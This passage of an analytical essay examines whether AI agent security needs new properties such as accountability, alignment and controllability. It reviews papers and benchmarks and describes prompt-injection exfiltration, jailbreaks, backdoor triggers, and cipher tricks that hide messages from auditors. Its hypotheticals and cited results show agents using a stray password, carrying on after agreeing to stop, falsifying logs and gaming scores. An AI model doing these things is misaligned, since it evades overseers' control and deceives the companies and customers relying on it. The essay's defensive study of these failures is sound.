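The other study ran 12,180 trials on seven AI models of different designs. It covered seven weaknesses, including made-up citations, planted errors and emotional framing, and tested each under normal use, under attack, and under attack with a defence in place. Aydin measures a defence by comparing how often the attack succeeds with and without it:

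*η = 1 − (success rate with the defence) / (success rate without it)*

An η of 1 means the defence stopped every attack, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made attacks more likely to succeed. For example, if an attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time without the defence and 94 per cent with it, η would be −1.35.

Aydin presents values of 0.96 for emotional framing and −1.35 for planted errors as evidence that identical defences can have opposite effects on different models, but these figures are for different weaknesses. For planted errors, the effect of prompts that told a model to verify its information ranged from none to the 135 per cent increase represented by −1.35. This is still a useful warning, because asking a model to check its sources sounds harmless but made things worse in some models.

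The ten-point risk scores need more caution because Aydin rescales them so that the weakest of the seven threats always gets 0 and the strongest gets 10. A score of 0 therefore does not mean there is no risk. Attacks meant to make a model adopt a false role score 0 for inherent risk, although their median success rate across the models was 21.7 per cent.

The trials measure how often particular attacks work. They would have given the same results if Aydin had classified every weakness under integrity, so they don't show whether new properties are needed.

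### Accountability and its neighbours

Other proposals concern whether people can find out afterwards what a system did and who was responsible. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, define AI security as ensuring accountability as well as protecting systems against unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. They call accountability "a distinct and essential component" because agents act with permissions and resources that people have lent them, so people need to be able to see, audit and control what the agents do.

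Suppose the travel company's agent pays a thousand refunds, all of them correct, but the company keeps no record of which request or instruction led to each payment. Nothing has leaked, changed improperly or gone offline, so only accountability has failed. An auditor can check for it by picking a refund and asking who authorised it, and here nobody could answer. The company can prevent this by giving each agent its own identity and logging what it does and on whose behalf. If the hotel group's system had required this, an agent with a stray password would have found it harder to pass for a member of staff.

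Accountability is among the strongest candidates on these tests, though it isn't new, since Clark and Wilson wanted a log of every transaction back in 1987. It also isn't atomic in Chang and colleagues' version, which includes being able to control an agent. A company can have a flawless record of what an agent did and still have been unable to stop it, so controllability needs a separate argument.

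Qi and colleagues keep the triad as their base and add two optional properties, one of which is auditability. Attackers can defeat auditability by hiding what a model is doing. Researchers have hidden a picture of a handwritten digit inside an ordinary photograph, so that a model that appeared to classify photographs was actually reading digits. Users have also written to chatbots in Morse code and simple letter-substitution ciphers, and the chatbots replied the same way. A company could store every such conversation and still not know what its agent had said until someone thought to decode the messages, so keeping a record does not by itself make a system auditable.

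The other added property is detectability, meaning that people can tell AI-generated content from human work. Qi and colleagues say it can fall under data integrity, though it concerns the integrity of *other* systems that receive the content. Detectability is also very hard to check when someone is trying to avoid detection. A developer can build a hidden statistical signal, or watermark, into a model's text, but in theory an unmarked text with the same meaning always exists, and a capable attacker can look for it. Watermarks remain useful where nobody is trying to remove them. Detectability is therefore easier to defend as an aid to openness than as a security property.

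In 2024 the consultancy NVISO proposed extending the triad to six properties, which it called the "Information Security Hexad". NVISO's *How AI forces us to expand our thinking about basic cybersecurity concepts* argues that the triad suited computers that processed data predictably, and that learned systems are less predictable. The three additions are transparency (the system's data, process and decisions are clear to users), traceability (someone can follow and document each part of the system) and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny what the system did).

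Traceability is close to what Chang and colleagues want from accountability, and it passes the tests for the same reasons. Non-repudiation is less clearly an addition, because the definition of integrity in US law already includes it. Transparency is the hardest to check. Wing doubts that it can ever be fully formalised, and a company could publish all its agent's weights without making anything clear to its customers. But in the case of the harmful order, transparency has a use that the others lack, because a customer who could see the instruction to offer only vouchers would at least know to look up her rights.

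### What a good security policy can already state

Someone who wants to keep only the original three properties can accept everything in these lists and still see no need for a fourth. If the company wants its agent to refuse dangerous requests, keep logs or identify itself as a machine, it can write that into its policy, at least under NIST's broader definition of a policy. If the agent then breaks the rule, the system has failed to do what its owners authorised.

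Once the policy forbids the agent to give customers instructions for making weapons, the company can call the jailbreak a loss of system integrity, and adding misuse as a separate property doesn't change that verdict. NIST's misuse category also depends on the company writing that rule, because it covers only attacks that circumvent restrictions the owner has imposed. "Misuse" is still a useful label for people who collect and compare attacks, and it may remind a company to write the rule in the first place.

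The reply fails for the harmful order because the agent did exactly what the company that writes the policy wanted. The conservative can answer that a *good* policy would never have allowed an unlawful instruction. That may be so, but then something outside the policy, in this case consumer law, decides whether the policy is good. Accountability doesn't help either, since the logs may show who gave the order and that the agent followed it exactly. Those logs would be strong evidence in court, but to identify the problem before then, an inspector would need a standard that the company could not rewrite.

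## Adding alignment or controllability as a property of AI agents

None of the additions discussed so far deals directly with the agent that found the hotel group's password and used it. The manager who wanted the claims cleared by Friday did not misuse anything, and a complete log would have recorded the login without preventing it. Alignment and controllability come closer, because an aligned agent would have respected the limits its principals intended and left the password alone. Somebody could also have stopped a controllable agent before it logged in.

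### Four conditions on every action

Alignment as a whole is too broad for a security team to check. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) turns part of it into conditions on each step that a large language model (LLM) agent takes. The same step can be legitimate or a breach, depending on its context. Deleting a file is legitimate if the agent's user asked for it, but a breach if the request came from an attacker through a web page. The context needed to judge a step consists of the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's stored memory, the state of the systems around it, the list of authenticated sources, and a map of which sources may access or influence which others. A source is anything that produces information, including users, web pages, tools and the agent itself.

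Siu and colleagues use a cooking assistant as their example and propose four properties:

- Task alignment. The agent may pursue the task the user requested, and the steps so far still serve it. The assistant fails if it is ordering ingredients, sees that the recipe recommends a particular pan, and starts shopping for a skillet.
- Action alignment. Each single step serves the task. An assistant that someone has asked for recipes fails if it switches on the microphone to listen for talk about ingredients.
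- Source authorisation. The instructions behind a step come from authenticated sources. The assistant fails if a recipe page names a payment card and the assistant pays with it.
- Data isolation. Information flows only where the map of permissions allows. The assistant fails if it mentions one user's grocery budget to another.

Task alignment can fail without an attacker, as when the assistant buys a skillet that nobody told it to buy. Siu and colleagues, however, are mainly concerned with attacks.

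They combine the properties in a formula. Write *O* for the condition that the agent may pursue the requested task, *T* for the condition that the steps so far serve it, and *A* for the condition that the next step serves it. *S* means that every instruction behind the step came from an authenticated source, and *D* that the map permits every flow of data. A step is secure if and only if

*O* and *T* and *A* and (*S* or *A*) and *D*.

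The "or *A*" allows for a user who tells the assistant to follow a recipe from a website. The instruction to bake at 350°F comes from a stranger, but following it serves the user's task. However, the formula already requires *A* outside the brackets, so the bracketed part is true whenever the rest is, and source authorisation has no effect. Siu and colleagues present paying with the named card as a violation, but they also say it serves the shopping task, so *A* holds and the payment counts as secure under the formula. The oven temperature and the card number both come from a stranger and serve the task, but only the user may choose how to pay, and someone has to specify that rule.

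### Prompt injection and jailbreaks redefined

Siu and colleagues object to defining prompt injection as any instruction in outside material, because the oven temperature in a recipe would then count as an attack. They define an indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's task. In a direct prompt injection, an authenticated user asks for something that conflicts with the operator's instructions, such as an explanation of a confidential pricing formula. A jailbreak is a request for a task the agent may never pursue. An agent that resists every jailbreak may still reveal the pricing formula, because explaining it to an auditor would be acceptable and the request is therefore not a jailbreak.

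The hostile email to the travel company is an indirect prompt injection if a stranger sent it. If a logged-in customer typed the same words into a complaint form, the source would be authenticated and the attack would be a direct prompt injection. Data isolation fails in both cases, because the customer records go to an outside address. The cooking assistant works for its user, but the travel company's agent works for the company and serves customers whom the company has no particular reason to trust, so authentication is a weaker reason to trust an instruction.

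The customer who spent an hour coaxing out dangerous instructions asked for something outside the permitted set, so task alignment failed. Siu and colleagues say in one passage that the model's safety training defines this set, and in another that the set is an ideal the training only approximates. If training defines the set, the agent is permitted to pursue anything its developer didn't train it to refuse. If the set is an ideal, somebody has to decide what belongs in it. Read literally, the formula also counts the agent as insecure when it *refuses* a forbidden request, because *O* depends on what the user asked for and not on what the agent did.

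### Who could make these judgements

Checking the conditions requires information that an agent's ordinary logs don't contain. Siu and colleagues specify this information as five functions. They call the functions oracles because each one is defined to return the right answer, whether or not anyone can build it.

| Question for the oracle | What could answer it today | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
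| What task did the user request? | The person who made the request, or software that compares texts by meaning | People leave most limits unstated |
| Do the steps so far serve the task? | A second language model acting as judge, or formal verification where exact rules exist | The judge may be inconsistent, and hostile text may mislead it |
| Does the next step serve the task? | The same methods | The same difficulties |
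| Which text caused the agent to take the step? | Methods that trace a model's attention or the influence of its inputs | They give only a rough answer |
| Where did that text come from? | Ordinary software, until the model mixes the text with everything else it has read | Nobody can reliably follow information through a neural network |

A manager could judge whether a refund served a customer's request, but couldn't do this for every message in a busy inbox, so the company would probably use a second model to make that judgment. Because that model reads much of the same text as the agent, an attacker can write text meant to mislead both.

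Siu and colleagues support their analysis with results from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. Two defences that roughly check whether inputs or tool calls fit the task reduced successful attacks by 86 and 88 per cent. Marking off untrusted text, or repeating the user's request, reduced them by at most 28 per cent. But the defence that achieved the 86 per cent reduction also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent. A travel company would be unlikely to keep using a defence that made its agent mishandle so many honest requests.

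The password case shows that the judge's verdict can depend heavily on the exact question asked. Siu and colleagues define a step as aligned if it contributes to the task, and logging in to approve claims certainly helped clear them. But they reject the microphone recording for a different reason. They concede that listening might have turned up useful ingredients, but argue that a request for recipes doesn't authorise recording. The login also fails by that standard.

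The answer is firmer under data isolation. The approvals came from the agent, which had no permission to send anything to the hotel group's system, so entering them was a violation whatever the manager wanted. An investigator can establish this from a list of permissions, without judging the agent's goals.

The conditions are less effective against the invented rule and the harmful order. None of them requires an answer to be true, so a judge could decide that telling the customer about a sixty-day deadline served her request for information. The company ordered the agent to offer only vouchers, and the agent obeyed, so that step counts as secure unless whoever defines the permitted tasks has excluded misleading customers.

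Siu and colleagues say that the attacks documented in 87 papers all violate at least one of the four properties, but they don't claim that the four are sufficient. They leave out availability and attacks on training, so they don't cover the contractor's doctored examples. They also acknowledge that harmless steps can combine to cause harm. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared project and later open the project to everyone, with each step serving the task.

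### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that one condition should cover the whole path from a request to its effects: the result should faithfully reflect what the user intended. They compare an agent with a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a processor can run. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the original code prescribes, and researchers have proved this for CompCert, a C compiler. An agent similarly translates a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the tool calls into operations on a computer.

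The comparison helps locate faults, because something can go wrong at each stage of translation, but it helps less with deciding what counts as a fault. The meaning of C code is settled enough to prove that a translation is faithful to it, whereas an instruction like "clear the backlog by Friday" leaves the reader to guess which methods the manager would accept.

Intent-to-execution integrity has four component properties. Two of these are Instruction Integrity, which is close to source authorisation, and Data Flow Integrity, which is close to data isolation. Instruction Integrity requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, which may be an instruction to follow some outside document. Data Flow Integrity requires that sensitive data never go to unauthorised destinations, even if the agent read them in an earlier session.

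Tool Integrity means that every software component does what it is declared to do and has no hidden effects. Qu and colleagues added it because users of open frameworks such as OpenClaw install add-ons, called skills, written by strangers. In one campaign, attackers planted over 1,000 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public collection, and an audit of 42,447 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of them. Qu and colleagues criticise Siu and colleagues for assuming that tools are trustworthy. This is slightly unfair, because Siu and colleagues do discuss an ordering tool that diverts the goods and returns a false confirmation. But they expect the judge of the agent's steps to notice, and a judge who sees only the false confirmation has no evidence that anything is wrong.

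Judgment Integrity is the most original of the four. An agent that reviews scientific papers has to read the paper, and a sentence declaring that leading experts admire it may produce a kinder review, even though the sentence contains no instruction. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material the agent has to read, *δ* an addition that is irrelevant to the task, and *J* the agent's decision. Judgment Integrity requires that

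*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*,

where *d ⊕ δ* is the material with the addition. In other words, irrelevant additions must not change the decision.

An agent can satisfy this equation by giving the same wrong answer every time. For example, it might tell every customer a false refund deadline of sixty days, whether or not their messages contain irrelevant flattery. Applying the equation also requires deciding which additions are irrelevant. Qu and colleagues define them as additions that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner, which presupposes a correct answer.

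Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together are enough. At every step an agent reasons, constructs an action or executes one, and each property blocks a way for an attacker to corrupt one of these. This is a good argument about attackers, but it doesn't cover an agent that reasons badly without being attacked, because they define a violation as an effect that departs from the user's intent "due to attacks". In the password case, nobody attacked the agent, and it seems to have satisfied Instruction Integrity because the manager did tell it to clear the claims.

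Their review of 11 existing defences, based on how each works, found none that provides all four properties. They rate protection as provable, partial or absent. CaMeL is the strongest on the first two properties, and they credit it with full Instruction and Data Flow Integrity. It takes the agent's plan from the trusted user's request, so untrusted material cannot change the plan, and it tracks where data go. It does not protect the agent's judgement or the user of a dishonest tool. CaMeL and the five other general defences all assume that tools behave as advertised.

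The other five defences, all for OpenClaw, search for suspicious behaviour or limit what a skill can reach. All five give partial Tool Integrity. Three of them (IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw) have some mechanism for each of the four properties, but without guarantees. Combining a defence from each group would still leave judgement weakly protected.

CaMeL's guarantee would also have a drawback for the travel company. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that plans without seeing untrusted material does poorly at tasks that depend on it. All of the company's agent's work depends on such material, because its job is to read messages from strangers and decide what to do about them.

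### Goal integrity and the missing adversary

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of threats, drawn from 66 studies, that keeps the triad and adds several properties for agents. One is goal integrity, which means that the agent pursues its authorised objective, within the associated constraints, "without adversarial redirection". The taxonomy includes misaligned behaviour only where someone induced it, implanted it or could exploit it as a security failure, and does not treat alignment failures in general as attacks.

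The backdoor and the prompt injection both breach goal integrity, because the contractor and the sender of the email redirected the agent to their own purposes. Nobody redirected the agent that used the hotel group's password. It pursued the manager's objective throughout, so the case falls outside goal integrity, even though the agent ignored a limit that almost anyone would have assumed. An outsider who learned of the agent's habit of ignoring such limits could provoke it with tight deadlines. That would make the habit an exploitable vulnerability, but the hotel group incident would still have no attacker.

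The case does fit another of Baek and colleagues' properties, action and authorisation integrity, which requires an agent's actions to comply with the authority people have delegated to it and with the applicable security policies. The login breached this property because the agent had no permission to log in. The definition mentions no adversary, so nobody has to decide whether the agent was malicious. Data isolation leads to the same conclusion.

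Baek and colleagues also require that human or automated supervisors keep the information and authority they need to detect, constrain or stop unsafe behaviour. They put this under oversight and accountability, but it is very close to what others call controllability.

### Controllability in the ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define controllability in a joint standard, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The definition comes from their earlier standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which discusses controllability under the heading of trustworthiness, alongside reliability and robustness. The 2022 standard calls a system autonomous only if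 it can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such constraints, like the travel company's agent, is "heteronomous".

A controller is an "authorized human or another external agent", so it can be a program. It acts through control points, which are parts of the system's interface such as a switch or a function that receives signals. Under the 2024 document, a system can be controllable if it meets two conditions:

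- It can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

A system is in an "out of control state" if it is unsafe and can no longer receive or carry out feasible instructions. The cause may be as ordinary as a lost connection. ISO/IEC also treats the part that provides control and the part that provides the AI as separate systems, on the principle that an AI system doesn't control itself.

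Suppose the travel company could have suspended its agent's account at any time, which would have met the second condition. If the company's screens had shown only the number of claims still waiting, the first condition would have failed, because nobody would have known that the agent was about to log in as somebody else. The company would then have had no reason to suspend the account before that happened.

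### ControlBench

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that aligning a model doesn't guarantee that people can control it once it is in use. Their definition of controllability is stricter than the standards'. It requires that explicit signals reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain the system while it runs, and that the system remain useful when there are no such signals.

ControlBench is a benchmark of 900 high-risk tasks for agents. Each task gives the agent an objective and a restriction or stop condition that should prevent it from completing part of that objective. Language models generated and filtered candidate tasks, and human annotators revised and selected the final set. Six categories contain 150 tasks each: keeping unauthorised access to a system, tampering with trusted software components, running code or commands without authority, extracting hidden instructions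 or private configurations, evading rules and monitoring, and gathering information about internal systems.

Li and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents, all running on GPT-5.2, in isolated environments containing fake credentials. One version had no added safeguards, another used safety-oriented skills from OpenClaw's public collection (SafeSkills), and a third used a system that selects skills automatically (AutoSkills). They counted a failure whenever the agent completed or materially advanced the restricted behaviour. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in failure.

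| Tasks | OpenClaw alone | With SafeSkills | With AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The rate for extracting hidden instructions stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 in all three versions. The better of the two safeguards prevented about 45 failures in 900 tasks. Li and colleagues also report that agents often acknowledged a restriction, added a warning to their answer, and then continued towards the forbidden result. Someone who read only the acknowledgements and warnings could have concluded that the agent had complied.

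These results are good evidence that this kind of agent doesn't reliably follow restrictions given in natural language. They are weaker evidence for a difference between alignment and controllability, because many of the tasks have harmful objectives. A well-aligned agent would decline to help someone keep unauthorised access to a system even without a restriction, so a failure on such a task could equally count as a failure of alignment.

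The benchmark also tests obedience more than outside control. Li and colleagues gave each agent its task and restriction in a prompt, and they acknowledge that none of the three versions had a mechanism outside the model that could make a stop signal binding. A person with access to the machine could presumably have ended any session, and every session had a time limit. The version without safeguards had 15 minutes and up to eight retries, while the others had ten minutes and up to five retries. Some of the small improvement may therefore come from the shorter sessions.

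Li and colleagues note that ControlBench leaves out robots, finance and critical infrastructure, and that they tested only a few examples of current practice. They propose an architecture in which a separate layer approves tool calls before they run, keeps a stop order in force for the rest of the session and logs each intervention. They haven't built it, so the experiments show a need for something like it but not that it would work.

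### Alignment without control, and control without alignment

Four versions of the travel company's agent separate the two ideas more cleanly than the benchmark does.

1. Aligned and controllable. The agent pays the refunds that the terms allow and passes the hotel group's claims to a person, because approving them isn't its job. When an accountant presses a button to suspend payments, it stops in the middle of a batch.
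2. Aligned only. The agent handles claims just as the company would wish, but it runs on a contractor's server and nobody at the company can reach it at weekends. An airline collapses on Saturday, and the company wants to suspend refunds while it checks its insurance. The agent goes on paying until Monday under terms it has every reason to think are current.
3. Controllable only. The agent tries to use any password it finds. Every login to an outside system needs a person's approval, however, and a member of staff refuses each attempt.
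4. Neither. The agent uses the hotel group's password, the manager notices and tells it to stop, and it agrees and then carries on through another tool.

The second agent is possible because controllability depends on the equipment, staff and permissions around the model as well as on the model's dispositions. An aligned agent respects the limits its principals intend, and they intend to be able to stop it, so one could argue that alignment already includes controllability. An aligned agent would obey an instruction that reached it, but the company has no way to deliver one on Saturday, and training the model would not change that.

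Li and colleagues answer a related objection, that better training will eventually make controls unnecessary. They say that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability determines whether people keep their authority when the default is wrong or in dispute. The third agent's approval gate, for example, works even though no one has fixed the agent's bad habit.

The harmful order shows the limits of both properties. The agent that offered customers only vouchers was controllable, since the company could have changed the instruction in a minute. It was also aligned, judged by the company's intentions. One could argue that it wasn't, because a company can't *legitimately* give an unlawful order, but then consumer law sets the standard, as it did for a "good" security policy. The same argument doesn't work for controllability, because the voucher instruction was itself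 an exercise of control.

### Authority and what it leaves out

Controllability still fits the existing vocabulary of security better than alignment does, because it concerns who has authority over a system. A security policy already specifies who may read or change a file, and it can also specify who may suspend an agent. The controller in the ISO/IEC definition is an authorised party, like the boarding agent who prints the passenger list for his own flight.

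Controllability also does well on the four tests for a new property. It can fail while the triad holds, because a company that never fitted a stop switch has lost no data and suffered no tampering or outage. Its definition doesn't mention the other properties. The company can check controllability with a drill, by having someone press the switch during working hours and timing how long the agent takes to stop. If the agent stops too slowly or not at all, the company knows roughly what to build.

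Running that drill doesn't require a full account of good behaviour. But ISO/IEC defines control as comparing a system's output with the *expected* output and correcting any mismatch, so the controller needs some idea of what to expect before she can decide when to press the switch. She can work that out case by case, with the refund and the terms in front of her, which is much easier than writing rules in advance for every message a customer might send. But if the agent handles a thousand claims an hour, she can't look at each one.

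A control point also has to be defended, because it gives attackers a new target. An attacker who can press the stop switch can take the service offline, and one who can redirect the agent doesn't need to trick it. An agent that readily obeys commands is an improvement only if it checks who gave them, since the agent that forwarded the customer records was, in a sense, very easy to control. Li and colleagues accept that badly governed override mechanisms create risks and that someone has to decide who may use them.

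The 2024 document deliberately leaves open who or what is in charge. That lets a bank, a hospital or a travel company use it, but it also lets a company with perfect control over its agent claim controllability while the agent misleads customers. The definition would allow a regulator to hold the authority to suspend the agent, which might have helped the customers who were owed cash, but it doesn't require anyone to give a regulator that authority.

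If security added controllability but not alignment, it would lose little in the password case, because the hotel group objects that someone entered its system without permission, and permission lists already cover that. It would lose more with an agent that stays within its permissions while pursuing the wrong goal, such as one that closes complaints unread to improve its score. That agent has permission to close complaints, and its stop switch works, but nobody presses it because the figures look excellent. The agent has failed at task alignment, in Siu and colleagues' sense, and checking whether its steps still serve the customers' requests might expose the failure.

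Misalignment can also corrupt the information that controllability relies on. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes falsified the record of what they had done. A controller who relies on such a record may have the means and full authority to stop an agent but be wrong about what it is doing.

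## Whether correct behaviour can be stated and checked as a security property

A controller reads an agent's log to find out what it has done. Computer scientists call an idealised version of this log a trace, which records, in order, the steps a system took or the states it passed through. Researchers in formal security express rules about behaviour as rules about traces, which lets them prove which rules a program can enforce while a system runs. Some of the rules people want for AI agents can be expressed this way, but others depend on facts that no trace contains.

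### Safety properties in the formal sense, and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent a program's run as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. For example, "never pay the same claim twice" is the set of all runs in which no claim is paid more than once.

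A safety property in the formal sense rules out some bad thing. It has no special connection with injury, and one of Alpern and Schneider's examples is a rule that requests must receive service in the order they arrive. What matters is that a violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. If *P* is the property, *σ* is a run that violates it and *σᵢ* is the first *i* steps of that run, then

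for some *i*, *σᵢβ* ∉ *P* for every possible continuation *β*.

Paying a claim twice fits this definition. The company might get the money back, but the run would still contain two payments.

A liveness property requires a good thing to happen eventually. Formally, every finite beginning *α* has some continuation *β* for which *αβ* ∈ *P*. "Every valid claim eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because the answer might still arrive however long a customer has waited. She can therefore never prove from a log that the company has broken the rule. If the company promises an answer within fourteen days, the rule becomes a safety property in the formal sense, and she can prove a breach on the fifteenth day.

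Alpern and Schneider show that every property is the intersection of a safety property, in the formal sense, and a liveness property. For instance, "Pay each valid claim exactly once" combines never paying a valid claim twice (safety) with eventually paying each one (liveness).

### What a monitor can enforce

Fifteen years later Fred Schneider of Cornell University, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce. (He is not Bruce Schneier, who equates integrity with correctness.) The monitors he considered watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break the policy, as firewalls and many operating-system controls do. They can observe what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

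He proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties in the formal sense. It has to judge each run without comparing it with others, and it has to act after a finite number of steps. It also can't allow an unacceptable beginning that later steps might correct, because the program might halt before reaching them.

Only part of the triad fits this class. Access control fits because a forbidden operation happens at a definite step, but a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for ever doesn't, because access could always come later. Adding a maximum wait in seconds turns the rule into a safety property in the formal sense, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing. Limits on what people can infer from a system's behaviour also fall outside the class.

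One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, after which it blocks sending. If "file" means a customer record, this monitor would have stopped the agent from forwarding the records after it read the hostile email. It would also stop the agent from replying to a customer after looking up their booking. Schneider points out that a monitor may enforce a stricter policy than the intended one, but it then forbids some acceptable runs. A monitor can even enforce a policy that forbids every run.

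David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) note in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* that a monitor able to edit a program's actions, instead of only blocking them, can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class. A rule that requires the agent to do something useful is still much harder to enforce than one that forbids something harmful.

### Rules that compare several traces

Noninterference is the best-known rule that cannot be verified from a single trace. For confidentiality, it requires that changing secret information does not change what an outsider observes.

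Suppose a customer called Ann asks the agent whether a certain hotel is good for a quiet weekend, and the agent suggests the one down the road. If the agent gives that reply only when Ann's ex-husband has booked the first hotel, she can work out where he is staying. The reply looks innocent on its own, so an investigator can find the leak only by comparing the conversation with another run in which everything is the same except the ex-husband's booking.

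*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such rules a general form. A property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of properties, so a hyperproperty can describe all the runs a system can produce and the relations between them. The paper mentions service level agreements as another example. A promise about a company's average response time has this form because a single reply can't show whether the company has kept it.

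The logics engineers normally use to check programs refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) proposes two logics that can refer to several runs at once, and presents a prototype checker for a fragment of one of them.

Some of the rules people want for AI agents also compare runs. Qu and colleagues' equation for an agent's judgement compares the agent's decision with and without an irrelevant addition. The company could test for the contractor's backdoor by sending the same refund request with and without the odd phrase. This is easier with an agent than with a human clerk, because the company can reset the agent between requests, but it has to guess the phrase. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies can differ even when no secret or trigger influenced them. The company therefore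 has to compare how often each kind of reply occurs over many runs.

### Two rules for the travel company's agent

The travel company might start with the rule "never send customer records outside the company". In the prompt injection, the relevant part of the trace is short:

1. The agent reads a message from an unknown sender.
2. It looks up other customers' bookings.
3. It sends the bookings to an outside address.

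The violation occurs at the third step and nothing later can undo it, so this is a safety property in the formal sense. A monitor that detects the third step before it executes can block it without information about why the agent attempted it.

As worded, though, the rule would also block a booking confirmation, since customers are outside the company. The company presumably means that a customer's record may go only to that customer, to staff who need it, and to the hotels and airlines on her booking. A monitor can still check this, but somebody has to keep the lists of permitted recipients. The monitor must also recognise every route by which records can leave. Schneider warns that there may be many ways for a program to send messages, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, an agent could put one customer's address in the notes field of another's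 hotel reservation, and a monitor that watches only the email tool would miss it.

No property of an agent's traces matches the rule "never give harmful advice", because whether advice is harmful can depend on facts that the traces don't record. Suppose a customer asks for a good walk near her hotel, and the agent recommends the coastal path. That is usually good advice, but it could get her killed if a landslide took away part of the path last night. The conversation may be identical in both cases, so any set of traces either includes both or excludes both.

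The company could widen the trace to include the state of the path and what happens to the customer. Then "no customer gets hurt by following our advice" becomes a safety property in the formal sense, because an injury happens at a definite point and can't be undone. But a monitor would detect the violation only when the customer fell, too late for halting the agent to help her. Schneider's monitor had the same limitation with the clock, because it controlled the program but not the clock that broke the rule.

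The company can write a narrower rule that a program can check, such as "recommend a path only if the local authority listed it as open today". The customer might still twist her ankle, and the agent would refuse to recommend good paths that the authority doesn't list. Like a list of forbidden outputs, this rule replaces the harm with something that can be seen in a trace. A proof about traces can't show whether the rule tracks the harm closely enough, because that depends on facts about the world.

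### Who writes the specification

Writing in 1985 about how to prove that a computer system is secure, Young, Boebert and Kain argued that a program without a specification cannot be incorrect, only surprising. An ordinary booking program usually has at least a rough specification, because somebody had to decide what it should do before writing it. A developer can train a language model without deciding this first, using examples of good answers in particular cases. The model will still respond in some way to cases the examples don't cover.

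Developers publish rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, revises the answers, and then trains on the results. Apertus, a Swiss model, learned from principles based on Swiss constitutional values.

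Such documents supply part of a specification. If the rules forbid the model to give instructions for making weapons, a jailbreak that obtains them produces an error, not just unexpected output, and people outside the developer can identify it. This strengthens the case for calling the jailbreak a loss of system integrity, because that case depends on somebody having stated what the model must refuse.

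But a specification has to settle whether a given behaviour is right, and general principles often don't. Two conscientious reviewers could apply the same principle about avoiding harm and disagree about whether the agent should have mentioned the coastal path. Developers can add examples and priorities to reduce the disagreement, but they can't foresee every conversation. The rules also can't contain the travel company's refund terms, so at most they can require the model to be honest about them.

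Villa and colleagues observe that, without regulatory oversight, the developer decides what counts as truth and ethical behaviour for its model. If a developer trains a model to tell people that elephants can fly, the model meets the developer's objectives by saying so. Published rules therefore let people check whether a model behaves as its developer intended, but not whether those intentions are good. The rules can still be useful when the company deploying the model is at fault. If the developer's rules forbid a model to deceive users even on an operator's instructions, the agent that offered customers only vouchers broke a rule that the travel company could not change.

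Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Agentic AI* that most benchmarks for agents provide no concrete policy, so evaluators often have no specification to work from. They also describe how permitted actions can together break a rule. In their example, an agent allocating capacity on a 5G network repeatedly lowers the priority of the part reserved for the emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but the reserved part misses its required recovery time, even though nobody attacked the agent. Catching this requires a rule about the whole trace, and Lotfi and colleagues say that language models that turn written standards into formal rules can't guarantee that the rules are complete, consistent or faithful to the original.

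### Alignment contracts

David and colleagues start from a case where somebody has already written most of the specification. A security firm uses an agent to look for weaknesses in a client's websites, within limits set by the client's letter. The agent may test the client's subdomains, use only two kinds of web request that read information, and make at most 10,000 requests. It may not touch local files or start programs, and it may send reports only to the operator's dashboard. An agent that refused to attack anything would be useless, so the aim is to allow attacks inside these limits and block them outside.

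Even this letter does not cover every case. For example, one of the client's subdomains might point to another company's servers, and somebody has to decide whether the agent is allowed to test them.

An alignment contract states the limits in a form that a program can apply. An *event* is one attempted effect, such as a web request or a file access. The monitor allows event *e*, after the events already in trace *τ*, only if it passes five checks:

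- Scope: the target of *e* is one the operator has authorised.
- Allowed effects: *e* is of a permitted type, with permitted details.
- Forbidden effects: *e* is not on the list of prohibitions, which overrides the list of permissions.
- Budget: for each limited resource *r*, cost*ᵣ*(*e*) + Σ cost*ᵣ*(*eⱼ*) ≤ *B*(*r*), where the sum covers all the events in *τ*.
- Disclosure: every flow of data that *e* declares goes to a destination permitted for that class of data.

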